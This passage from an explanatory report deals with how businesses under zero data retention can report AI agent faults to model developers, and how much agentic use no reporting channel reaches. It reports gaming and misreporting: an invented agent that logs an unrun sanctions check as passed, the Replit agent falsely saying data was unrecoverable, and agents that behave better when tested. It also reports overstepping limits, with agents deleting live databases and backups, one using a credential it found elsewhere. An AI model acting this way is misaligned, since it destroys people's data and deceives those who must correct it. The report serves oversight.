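| Anthropic's safety address | Safety issues and jailbreaks | Possibly; Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks, account abuse | Possibly; the reporter must show plausible and material harm |
| OpenAI's alerts under Private Safety Processing | Alerts and enforcement decisions | Yes; the customer chooses what to share |
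| Microsoft's Copilot diagnostic logs | Problems with Copilot's responses | No; the conversations are the main content |
| AI Incident Database | Harm from AI systems, mainly from published accounts | Yes, but the matter becomes public |

Anthropic's safety address appears in its responsible disclosure policy, and a deployer should check that it is still current before using it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog that outsiders maintain, suits cases that newspapers have already reported. A bank is unlikely to publish its own compliance failure there, and an entry wouldn't by itself alert the developer's researchers.

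The bounty may not cover the bank's case. OpenAI (2026) opened it in March for safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities, including potentially harmful actions by "an agentic OpenAI product". The bank's agent uses an OpenAI model but is the bank's own product. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case, if they open a direct path to user harm and discrete steps could fix them. A tendency to claim unfinished work as finished probably has no such fix, since the remedy may be to retrain the model.

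The program's standard of proof also suits attacks better than occasional misbehavior. For prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker takes control of an agent, the attack must succeed at least half the time. OpenAI does not apply this threshold to the other categories, but if it did, the program would exclude an agent that invents one sanctions result in twenty, an error rate no bank could tolerate. The bank can still submit the case, as long as it also uses another route.

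### Preparing a report under ZDR

A customer with ZDR has to produce the evidence itself, and most of the work comes before anything has gone wrong.

1. Keep the transcripts. The bank should save every request and reply in full on its own systems, for long enough to cover its audit cycle. If it audits files every quarter, 30 days is too short. It can't fall back on Anthropic's Compliance API either, because that does not capture local sessions under ZDR.

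2. Record the setting along with the words. Each session needs the exact model version, the system prompt, the list of tools, the time and the identifier that the developer's API returns with each request. It also needs the whole sequence of actions, including calls that failed. Developers update models and deployers edit prompts, so three months later nobody will remember which combination was running.

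3. When someone finds a fault, stop the deletion of that session and search for similar ones. The bank's engineers can look for every file that contains "passed" without a matching query number. One false entry is an anecdote, and a count out of several thousand files tells the developer something about frequency.

4. Check the bank's own software. The saved request will show whether the time-out error reached the model. If it didn't, the report should go to the bank's engineers.

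5. Remove confidential matter but keep the structure. Each name should get the same substitute wherever it appears, so that a reader can still follow which applicant an action concerned. Error messages, tool results and the order of events should stay exactly as they were. The report should say what the bank replaced, in case the replacement matters. The bank should also assume that the developer will keep whatever it sends, since ZDR covers API traffic and a support ticket is something else.

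6. Try to reproduce the fault on synthetic data. The engineers can invent an applicant, connect the agent to a dummy database that always times out, and run the same task many times. They should then repeat it with a working database for comparison.

7. Send the report by two routes, for instance to the account manager and to a safety address, and mention each in the other. Ask for an acknowledgment, a case number and the name of the team that now has it. If nobody replies within a week or two, the bank should ask again.

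The sixth step needs the most care, because a few clean runs prove very little. If the fault appears with probability *p* in each run, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 4.5 percent, 20 runs would miss the fault about 40 percent of the time. Even 200 runs without a false entry would only suggest, at 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below roughly 1.5 percent. A bank that opens thousands of accounts a year could still have dozens of false entries at a lower rate. Failing to reproduce the fault is therefore no reason for the bank to withhold the report, but it should state that it could not reproduce the fault.

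The synthetic case should also look real, because an applicant called Test Company Ltd of 123 Example Street may be enough to reveal to the agent that it is being tested. An agent that behaves better when it detects a test would lead the bank to doubt a genuine fault.

Because synthetic data involves no real applicants, the bank can also run the reproduction in an OpenAI project with ZDR switched off. OpenAI then has its own copy of the runs until it deletes its logs, but the bank should still attach the transcripts and send the report promptly.

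### A standard form for reporting flaws

Much of this resembles what software companies already do with security bugs. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI needs an equivalent. They wrote mainly with outside researchers in mind, who have no agreed way to report a flaw they find in a model. But their definition of a flaw is broad enough to cover the bank's case, because it includes behavior that violates an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

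They proposed that researchers use a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A shared body would then pass reports to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often turns up in others.

The core of their form asks for:

- who is reporting, with the option of anonymity
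- the system and its version
- an identifier for the session
- when the flaw occurred and when the reporter submitted it
- the context in which it occurred
- a description of the flaw, including how to reproduce it
- the written or unwritten policy that the behavior violated

Other fields depend on the kind of flaw. If someone has already suffered harm, the form has fields for what happened and who was harmed. If the flaw is a hazard that has not yet caused harm, it has fields for examples, materials for replication and a statistical argument about how common the behavior is.

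ZDR makes one of these fields, the session identifier, less useful, because the developer can't use it to look up the text of the session. It may still help the developer check which model version answered and when, but the developer has to rely on the cleaned transcript for the rest. The field for the violated policy is useful to the bank because it helps the support desk see that this isn't an ordinary outage. "The agent made an error" could describe almost anything, so "the agent reported a check that it had not completed" is a more useful description.

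The proposals have been only partly adopted so far. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty moves toward the second, since it accepts problems that a security program would reject, but it excludes jailbreaks and most ordinary misbehavior. OpenAI's announcement does not mention a common report form or a way to pass findings to other developers. The incident framework OpenAI introduced in September may standardize how its own staff record a case, but it would not give deployers a form to fill in. For now, the bank can use the proposed fields as headings in an ordinary email.

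### Two reports of the same fault

Here is a report that the bank might plausibly send:

> Your model lied to us. Our onboarding agent said a sanctions check had passed when it hadn't been done. This is completely unacceptable for a regulated bank. We can't send logs because we have zero data retention. Please fix this urgently.

Every factual statement about the agent in the report is true, but the developer can't act on it. The report doesn't identify the model, the date or the request, gives no reason to think the bank's own software was working, and describes zero data retention incorrectly. The developer's support staff would probably reply with advice on writing prompts.

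A useful report takes a page. The bank, the model and all the figures below are invented.

> **Subject:** Agent recorded a sanctions check as passed after the check timed out
>
> **Reporter:** Head of model risk, with a direct telephone number. We also sent this report to our account manager.
>
> **System:** Model X, version of July 14, 2026, through the Responses API. ZDR was on and response storage was off. We built the agent and run it on our own servers.
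>
> **Times:** The fault occurred on August 3, 2026, at 10:42 UTC. Internal audit found it on November 9, and we reported it on November 20.
>
> **Identifiers:** We have attached nine request identifiers, in order. The false entry is in the reply to the eighth.
>
> **Context:** The system prompt tells the agent to query the sanctions database for every applicant and record the result. We have attached the prompt and the definitions of both tools.
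>
> **What happened:** In its seventh reply, the agent called the search tool, which returned "request timed out". The agent did not call it again. In its eighth reply, it wrote "sanctions check: passed" to the file, and in its ninth it told the clerk that all checks were complete.
>
> **What should have happened:** The agent should have tried again or recorded that the check did not run.
>
> **Checks on our own software:** The saved eighth request contains the time-out message, so the model received it. The database's log shows no completed query for this applicant.
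>
> **Reproduction:** With an invented applicant and a database that always times out, the agent wrote "passed" in 9 of 200 runs. With a working database, it made no false entry in 200 runs. We ran these tests on November 18 in a project with ordinary retention, and have attached the transcripts and identifiers.
>
> **Impact:** We searched 3,100 files and found two more false entries. We have since run all three missing checks, and none produced a match. Our software now blocks any account without a query number.
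>
> **Removed:** We replaced each name, address and passport number with a consistent substitute and changed nothing else.
>
> **Request:** Please acknowledge this report, give us a case number and tell us which team has it. You may share the synthetic transcripts with other developers.

A researcher who receives this can see within a few minutes that the error message was in the model's context when it wrote "passed". The model failed in 9 of 200 runs, and the developer can repeat the test on its next model, using a fictional applicant and a database that anyone can imitate.

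## Estimating how much agentic and high-stakes use no reporting channel reaches

No developer appears to publish the share of its traffic that runs under ZDR, and OpenAI doesn't seem to publish the share under its Modified Abuse Monitoring either. When OpenAI renewed its commitment to ZDR in August, it referred to "eligible API customers" without saying how many there are or how much of its traffic they send. Anthropic says only that "some" customers may have such an arrangement if it approves. Outsiders therefore have to piece together an estimate of how often a case like the bank's could go unreported, and the resulting range is wide.

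### Three gaps to keep apart

A deployment can lack a transcript, an automated check or a way for people to complain, and each gap needs its own figure:

- *z* is the share of use for which the developer has no stored transcript. A copy on the deployer's servers doesn't count, because the developer sees it only if someone sends it.
- *s* is the share that no automated system scans for misbehavior. A scan for misuse doesn't count.
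- *n* is the share with no working route for a person's report. An employee or end user who noticed a fault there could not, in practice, get word of it to anyone at the developer who can act on it.

OpenAI keeps no transcripts from the bank with ZDR, but the bank can write to an account manager. The start-up is on default terms, so OpenAI keeps its transcripts for 30 days, but the start-up knows nobody there and can only try the general support desk. Counting only the customers with ZDR would include the bank and miss the start-up.

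The value of *z* also depends on how long after a fault someone looks. After three months, the developer has usually deleted its ordinary abuse monitoring logs too, so *z* is close to 100 percent for much of the API traffic on default terms. The estimates below are for one week after the fault, when a report could still lead the developer to its own logged copy.

### How far the gaps overlap

The hardest use to learn anything about has neither a transcript nor a route. Nobody can tell the developer about a fault, and the developer has no record to search. Exact values of *z* and *n* would still not give the size of this group, because the two gaps might fall on the same deployments or on different ones. The share with both gaps must lie between

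max(0, *z* + *n* − 1) and min(*z*, *n*).

In a hypothetical set of 100 agent sessions, 50 have no stored transcript (*z* = 0.5) and 70 have no reporting route (*n* = 0.7). Those counts add up to 120, so at least 20 sessions must have both gaps. At most 50 can, because only 50 lack a transcript. The share with both gaps is therefore between 20 and 50 percent. If the gaps were independent, it would be 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent.

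With the same inputs, between 70 and 100 percent of sessions have at least one of the two gaps. The bank's and the start-up's sessions are both in this larger group, although the bank can still get a report through.

When the automated scan is included, the lower limit is max(0, *z* + *s* + *n* − 2) and the upper limit is the smallest of the three shares. If 90 percent of the sessions had no scan for misbehavior, between 10 and 50 percent would have no transcript, no scan and no route.

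Some terms make the gaps coincide. For example, ZDR also blocks the feedback command in Claude Code. But a customer usually has to talk to the provider to get ZDR. For Claude Code, Anthropic's account team enables it for each organization individually, so these customers are more likely than most to have a named contact.

That link between ZDR and a human contact may be weakening. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests to many developers' models. According to Vercel's *Team-wide Zero Data Retention and prompt training controls now on AI Gateway*, a team can now enforce ZDR on all its requests from a settings page, without reaching an agreement with each provider. A team that does this could have ZDR without knowing anyone at the developer, though the announcement is not evidence of how many teams have done so.

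Separate figures for different types of customer would narrow the range. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all agentic use comes from regulated firms, with *z* at 0.8 and *n* at 0.4, and half from start-ups, with *z* at 0.1 and *n* at 0.9. Across all agentic use, *z* averages 0.45 and *n* averages 0.65, which puts the share with both gaps between 10 and 45 percent. Calculating each group separately gives 20 to 40 percent for the regulated firms and 0 to 10 percent for the start-ups, which puts the overall share between 10 and 25 percent.

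### What the usage data show

Most of the usable figures come from Anthropic, which samples conversations and has Claude sort them by task. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) was its first to cover business use of its API. In 77 percent of the API transcripts, the customer handed over a task more or less whole, which Anthropic calls automation. In 12 percent, a person and the model worked on the task together. Conversations in the Claude.ai chat app split almost evenly between these two patterns.

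In typical API use, according to Anthropic, the business supplies the context, Claude does the task, and the output goes directly to end users or other software. The output may take effect before anyone at the business reads it. Automated use isn't always agentic, though. A shop could have Claude translate thousands of product descriptions without giving it any tools.

The 77 percent figure is also out of date. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March edition that by February, automation had fallen sharply in the API data and Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic.

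The most useful detail in the 2025 report for estimating *z* is in a footnote. Anthropic drew its sample from customers who together made up roughly half of its first-party API use, meaning traffic that doesn't go through a cloud company's own service. Anthropic doesn't explain in the footnote why the other half was missing. Customers with ZDR are obvious candidates, since Anthropic would normally have no stored conversations of theirs to sample. Other customers may have been missing for other reasons, such as contracts that rule out this kind of research. If every ZDR customer was in the missing half, ZDR covered at most about half of Anthropic's direct API use in August 2025. That is a weak upper bound, but it's the only published number relevant to the question.

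The later editions give more detail about the kind of work involved. Anthropic (2026) reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 46 percent of API use in November 2025. Office and administrative support made up 13 percent, up three percentage points since August, and Anthropic took this rise as a sign that businesses were automating back-office work such as email, document processing and scheduling. The bank's agent would fit in this category. Anthropic also found that two other kinds of API work at least doubled their shares between November and February. One was sales outreach, and the other was automated trading and market operations, which includes watching positions and proposing specific investments. Errors in that work could cost a lot of money, although its share of API use may still be small.

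Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) deals with the stakes more directly. Anthropic randomly sampled nearly a million tool calls from its public API and had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of each from 1 to 10. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible.

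The last figure, though reassuring, doesn't measure high-stakes use. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is often harmless. The bank's false sanctions entry could lead it to open an account for a sanctioned company, but writing that entry probably wouldn't count as irreversible because the bank could correct it in a few seconds. The risk scores are also an uncertain measure, because Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. Among Anthropic's examples, the highest average score, 6.0, belongs to a group of calls that built hidden ways to steal API keys. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place.

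The sample could easily miss unusual and serious uses. To protect privacy, Anthropic dropped groups with too few calls or customers. If only one electricity company uses Claude to help run its grid, that use won't appear in the published results. Anthropic doesn't say in the post whether the sample included customers with ZDR. If it didn't, the results leave out many of the regulated firms that handle money and medical records, and 0.8 percent may be too low for business use as a whole.

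None of this measures *n*, but the human involvement figures help show whether anyone could notice a fault. Anthropic treats the 73 percent as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. So at least 27 percent of the calls had no human involved at that point, rising to at least 33 percent for the most complex tasks. Someone may have reviewed the results later, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic couldn't see.

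Even people who supervise agents can't read everything the agents write. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read all that their Claude agents wrote. Anthropic's staff use agents far more than most companies do, so these figures can't be assumed to hold at a bank, for example. But they suggest that a feedback button will catch a smaller share of faults as agents do more of the work.

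### The parts that are missing

Consumer and business use are hard to separate because people also use consumer products for work. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) classified about 35 percent of weekday conversations in its chat app and in Cowork, its agent for office work, as personal. The figure rose to just under 50 percent at weekends, when about half of the conversations were still for work or study.

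Revenue is a poor measure of use because API customers pay by the token, a small unit of text that models process, while chat subscribers mostly pay a fixed fee. A dollar from each therefore buys a different amount of use. Surveys by investors and vendors might show which models companies buy, but they don't distinguish companies that buy Claude with ZDR from those that buy it without.

The OpenAI research on real conversations described earlier used ChatGPT conversations and the company's own employees, so it does not measure how API customers are divided among the six settings. An estimate for OpenAI has to rely on Anthropic's data, and Anthropic cautions that agents built on other companies' models may show different patterns.

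The Economic Index also leaves out cloud use through Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, because it covers only API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic. Anthropic is least likely to be able to see this cloud traffic.

Outside researchers can't yet fill these gaps. This spring, Anthropic let three research institutions design their own studies of Claude conversations. It believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. But Anthropic ran the analyses itself, with a tool that hides individual conversations, and left out API customers and anyone on a Team or Enterprise plan.

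The table shows what each set of figures covers. "Unclear" means that the published description leaves the matter open.

| Data | Period | Sample | Customers with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic Economic Index report* | August 2025 | 1 million API transcripts, from customers with about half of direct API use | Unclear; perhaps in the missing half |
| Anthropic, January edition | November 2025 | 1 million Claude.ai conversations and 1 million API records | Unclear |
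| Anthropic, March edition | February 5 to 12, 2026 | 1 million conversations from Claude.ai and the API | Unclear |
| Anthropic, June edition | Spring 2026 | Continuous sample of chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API use | Unclear |
| Anthropic, agent autonomy | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 998,481 API tool calls, plus Claude Code sessions | Unclear |
| Anthropic, outside researchers | Spring 2026 | About 500,000 Claude.ai and 250,000 Claude Code conversations | None |
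| Wilmers and colleagues | To August 2026 | Anthropic's own employees | None |

### What to count

The share of use that no channel reaches can be small or large depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose a company has 1,000 sessions in a month. In 900 of them, employees ask a chat assistant to explain something, and the developer keeps a transcript and provides a feedback button. In the other 100, an agent builds software under ZDR and nobody has a way to report a fault.

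Ten percent of the company's sessions are out of reach of any reporting channel. Anthropic found that work conversations in which Claude built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. If the company's sessions follow those ratios, at least 62 percent of its tokens are out of reach. If each agent session makes 40 tool calls and each explanation makes one, 82 percent of its tool calls are out of reach. If only the agents can change the company's live systems, nearly all of the potential for serious harm is out of reach.

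One misbehavior report normally describes one session, so sessions are the natural unit to count. But Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so even Anthropic could not work out the share of API sessions that no reporting channel reaches. Its published API figures instead count single exchanges or tool calls, which gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps, particularly coding agents. Anthropic notes that Claude Code breaks a job into smaller API calls, which the Economic Index then labels as distinct tasks.

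Harm would be the best unit for setting priorities, but it is the hardest to measure. Suppose customers with ZDR make 20 percent of all tool calls but half of the irreversible ones. If 0.8 percent of calls are irreversible, a million calls would include 4,000 irreversible actions with no transcript at the developer. A report that gave only the 20 percent figure would greatly understate the problem.

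Token counts are the most practical compromise. They reflect the extra work agents do. Developers charge by the token, so they have to count tokens for customers with ZDR as well.

### Forces that raise or lower the share

Regulated firms push *z* upward. Business customers objected that Anthropic's 30-day rule made it hard to use its most capable models with sensitive information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by September Anthropic was backing away from the rule. The temporary ZDR option for the Fable models, described earlier, is one result. OpenAI presents its continued ZDR as a response to customer demand.

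However, developers store hosted agents' sessions even under ZDR. If businesses stop running agents on their own servers and have the developer run them instead, *z* will fall for agentic use even if no contract changes.

The newest models lower *z* mainly when customers buy them directly. Customers who buy a Covered Model this way must normally accept data retention. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company holds the retained data, so the effect on *z* is much smaller than the rule suggests.

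If Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lead more companies to avoid storing data with the developer, *z* will rise. *s* will fall if the systems' automated checks cover misbehavior as well as misuse. Neither system gives the bank's clerk a way to complain, so *n* would stay about the same.

Agentic use is also growing. According to Anthropic, the share of code projects on GitHub with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Even if *z* and *n* stayed the same, the number of sessions with neither a transcript nor a reporting route would grow as agentic use grows.

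### Low, middle and high estimates

A rough estimate of *z* for agentic business use needs two inputs. One is the share that goes through clouds where the developer can't see conversations, called *c* here. The other, *r*, is the share of the remainder for which the developer stores nothing, usually because of ZDR. Together they give

*z* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

In the middle case, a fifth of use goes through such clouds, and the developer stores nothing for a quarter of the rest. This gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 percent.

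Of these inputs, only *r* has any connection to published data. Its high value, 50 percent, comes from the half of direct API use that Anthropic left out of its 2025 sample. The values of *c* are guesses. For *n*, the low case assumes that most large customers have an account manager who passes reports on, and the high case counts a route as working only if the deployer has tried it. For *s*, the low case assumes that 40 percent of agentic use runs under a monitor of agent conduct like the one OpenAI operates for its Astra models, and the high case assumes 5 percent.

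All the figures are shares of tokens, one week after a fault.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Use through clouds the developer can't see into (*c*) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Remaining use with nothing stored at the developer (*r*) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| No automated scan for misbehavior (*s*) | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| No working route for a person's report (*n*) | 40% | 70% | 90% |
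| *Results* | | | |
| No stored transcript (*z*) | 19% | 40% | 70% |
| Neither transcript nor route | 0–19% | 10–40% | 60–70% |
| No transcript, route or scan | 0–19% | 0–40% | 55–70% |
| Transcript, route or both missing | 40–59% | 70–100% | 90–100% |

The middle case, in which between 10 and 40 percent of agentic business use has neither a transcript nor a route, is the most plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out the others. For high-stakes use, *z* is probably higher than in the middle column, because banks and hospitals have the strongest reasons to ask for ZDR. Their *n* is probably lower, because they have account managers and compliance staff. The higher *z* raises the combined share and the lower *n* reduces it, so high-stakes use isn't necessarily harder to reach, even if more of it runs under ZDR.

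Knowing *z*, the share of agentic tokens for which the developer stores no transcript, would narrow the range most, because the share with neither a transcript nor a route cannot exceed *z*, whatever *n* is. If *z* were known to be 19 percent, that share would be at most 19 percent. Knowing that *n* was 70 percent would help much less, because with *z* anywhere between 19 and 70 percent, the share could still be anything from 0 to 70 percent.

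A developer could work out *z* for its direct customers without reading any conversations. It knows which accounts have ZDR and bills them by the token, and it could count a request as agentic if it included a list of tools. Amazon and Google would have to supply the figures for their own services. If *z* were as high as 70 percent, the combined share could still be anywhere from 10 to 70 percent, so someone would then have to find out how many deployers can get a report through.

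## Judging what the public record shows about business use

Without those figures, outsiders judge how AI models behave in business from news stories, incident databases and studies of stored conversations. A deleted database can appear in any of these sources, but the bank's false sanctions entry probably would not.

### How business cases came to light

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be rolled back, but he recovered it by hand. SFist (2025) reproduces his July 18 post on X and describes the screenshots he shared of the agent's messages. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive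 replied on July 20 and promised a refund and a postmortem.

On February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the live site and automated backups of DataTalks.Club, founder Alexey Grigorev's course platform. Nolan (2026) explains in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that a setup mistake on a new laptop had led the system to treat the live site as safe to delete. Grigorev wrote about the incident and said he had relied on the agent too much. The OECD's AI incident monitor cites his account in an entry dated March 7, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026).

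In April, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a credential problem during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume and the backups on it. Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly alerted the head of his hosting company, Railway, on X. His long follow-up post had more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib (2026) reported on the incident in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway says it restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

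Amazon's case came out much more slowly. In mid-December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending went offline in one region, reportedly for 13 hours. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Four unnamed people described the outage to the *Financial Times*, which published the story in February. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the claim that Kiro determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

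Amazon replied that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, had caused the outage, and that no customer had inquired about it. Both accounts could be true, since an agent can delete a live system only if someone has given it permission to. Only the session record, which Amazon presumably has but outsiders do not, could show whether the information available to Kiro should have kept it from deleting the system.

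The table adds two cases in which the developer had the data. Entries marked "inferred" follow from how the products work.

| Case | What happened | Who noticed | How it became public | Who held the transcript | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent deleted a live database during a freeze | The customer | His posts on X | Replit (inferred); the customer had screenshots | Apparently days |
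| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Outage after an agent changed a live system; Amazon blames user error | Amazon's staff (inferred) | Unnamed people told a newspaper | Amazon (inferred) | About two months |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Agent deleted a live site and its backups | The founder | His own account | The founder's computer (inferred) | Nine days at most |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent deleted a live database and its backups | The founder | His posts on X | The founder and Cursor (inferred) | Ten minutes |
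| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Model flattered users and agreed too readily | ChatGPT users | Users' complaints, then OpenAI's withdrawal of the update | OpenAI | Days |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Models gained unauthorized access to three organizations | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | Anthropic's disclosure of July 30 | Anthropic | Months for the earliest |

In three of the four business cases, the person who suffered the loss ran a small company and could publish the story without asking anyone. Crane also had a strong reason to publish, because he was still waiting to hear whether Railway could recover his data. A bank's auditor would need permission, and the bank has strong reasons not to give it. The companies most likely to negotiate ZDR resemble Amazon much more than PocketOS, and Amazon's case became public only because people talked to a reporter.

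It is unclear whether any of these customers had ZDR, so the cases can't show how much difference it makes. But none of the four first reports came from a model developer that had found the fault in its own records.

The public accounts are also weak evidence of what went wrong. The paper *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) warns that a headline can blame an agent for a mistake that people made, and Grigorev's setup error is partly an example. Journalists like to quote the agent's confession. Replit's agent said it had "panicked", and the Cursor agent listed the rules it had broken. A model writes such a confession after the event, in reply to an angry user, and the confession may not describe what led to the action. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. A list of the agent's tool calls would be far better evidence, but readers rarely get one.

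Later stories are very similar. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covers another reported deletion. In TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 of a programmer's working files and reported the loss itself. The programmer's Reddit post has since disappeared, leaving press coverage as the main public source.

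### What stored records added

Stored records don't help much if nobody is looking for the fault. OpenAI had the conversations when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but users still complained before it withdrew the update. Similarly, thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic found the three intrusions in its stored records only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 old evaluation runs.

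*Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, an essay on the company's August risk report, describes two other incidents that show the value of keeping records. For eleven months, a safety classifier failed to run on about 133 million conversations with contractors. Anthropic had kept the logs, so it could search them afterwards, and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help. In the other incident, an agent deleted a large number of tasks in a place that Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover. Execution logs were missing, and Anthropic couldn't determine what the agent had been trying to do. Under ZDR, a developer similarly lacks the records to investigate what happened in nearly all of a customer's sessions.

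Developers find more of the serious cases where they keep records. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 incidents in which agents escaped human control in some way. Only one happened in deployment, and the other 21 happened in evaluations, internal tests or training. Agents may well behave worse in those settings, since some evaluations ask them to attack things. But the developer can also read everything there, so the low count from deployment is poor evidence that customers' agents behave better. Discovery can be slow even with full access. In one incident, the developer took nearly eight weeks to detect the event and another six to disclose it.

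### What gets into an incident database

Researchers who want more than a handful of cases turn to public databases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 695 failures between agents and people, drawn from two databases with 3,754 entries in total. Those entries summarize and link to media reports, so a journalist usually has to cover a case before it is included. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor also follows reputable media. Some databases also accept submissions from the public, though businesses have little reason to make them.

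*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog devoted to agents, gives the best description of what this leaves out. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and had 487 records after merging duplicates. In 92 of these, an agent failed without an attacker provoking it, which is close to what misbehavior means here. Real harm followed in 87 of the 92.

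That figure is so high because hardly anyone publishes the harmless failures, not because 95 percent of such failures cause harm. By contrast, only two of the catalog's 199 records of responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities or threats involved real harm. Security researchers can earn money or credit for reporting a flaw that hasn't hurt anyone, but an office worker who catches and corrects a result an agent invented has no comparable reason to publicize it.

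Kumar and colleagues say their catalog can't be used to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many events went undisclosed. The catalog's figures also depend on its sources. In the main group of 336 records, 24 percent involved real harm, but that rises to 31 percent without the 75 records that came from a single website. The catalog excludes another 52 leads because the team could not retrieve a supporting source, and one would expect poorly documented cases from companies that keep few logs.

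Gaps in the public record carry over into testing. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* collects 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and rebuilds 96 of them as tests. The researchers sensibly favored incidents with the most detailed sources, since a vague report doesn't give enough information to rebuild an event, but a fault that no business documents will never become a test of this kind. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known set of security tests for agents, involve an attacker, so the tests would miss an agent that goes wrong by itself.

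### Studies that search real conversations

Searching conversations directly can reveal AI misbehavior that no victim or journalist has reported, but it only works on conversations that someone has kept and is allowed to study.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for conversations that may weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. The researchers sampled 1,499,397 interactions, and automated screening selected 110,233 (about 7 percent) for closer analysis. Selection doesn't mean that anything went wrong. Automated classifiers then processed the transcripts, and no person read the raw text.

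To help decide what to look for, the researchers had a model summarize conversations from Claude's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then made up examples and asked a researcher to rate each one from "none" to "severe" until the boundaries between ratings were clear. This is a reasonable way to define a concept as vague as disempowerment. However, it starts from conversations where the user could click a feedback button, and the bank's false entry is a different problem from an assistant encouraging a user's delusion. Such a study also can't normally include ZDR traffic.

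The OpenAI studies described earlier have similar limits. They drew on ChatGPT conversations and, for agents, on sessions from OpenAI's own staff, who know the models unusually well and work on OpenAI's systems. None of this evidence shows how often agents built by a hospital or an insurer misbehave.

Independent researchers have even less evidence. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looks for failures that users don't visibly react to, so it is especially relevant to the bank. It uses WildChat, a public collection of 1,039,785 ChatGPT transcripts. The researchers kept the 478,498 English ones, removed immediate refusals and hostile or explicit conversations, and drew a random sample of 100,000. But the transcripts date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come mainly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They can show how people miss mistakes in chat, but they provide very little evidence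 of how a 2026 agent behaves with access to a company's database.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how users scrutinize answers, combines a newer release of WildChat with conversations that people had shared publicly. The shared collection contains 129,584 conversations from five services, nearly three-quarters of them from ChatGPT. The researchers left out the 911 from Claude because their format didn't match. Both collections contain only conversations that users shared or opted in to include, which a compliance department would not allow.

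*CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to admit more outside researchers to its pilot. That won't help researchers study business use unless Anthropic also adds the API customers and business plans it left out. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it knew less about how others used Claude Opus 4.6 than about how its own staff did.

### How equal counts can hide a doubled rate

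Suppose a developer receives 20 misbehavior reports from consumers and 20 from businesses in the same month, and each group had a million sessions. The model could still have misbehaved more often for one group than the other, as the invented numbers below show.

| | Consumers | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Faults per 1,000 sessions | 1 | 2 |
| Faults | 1,000 | 2,000 |
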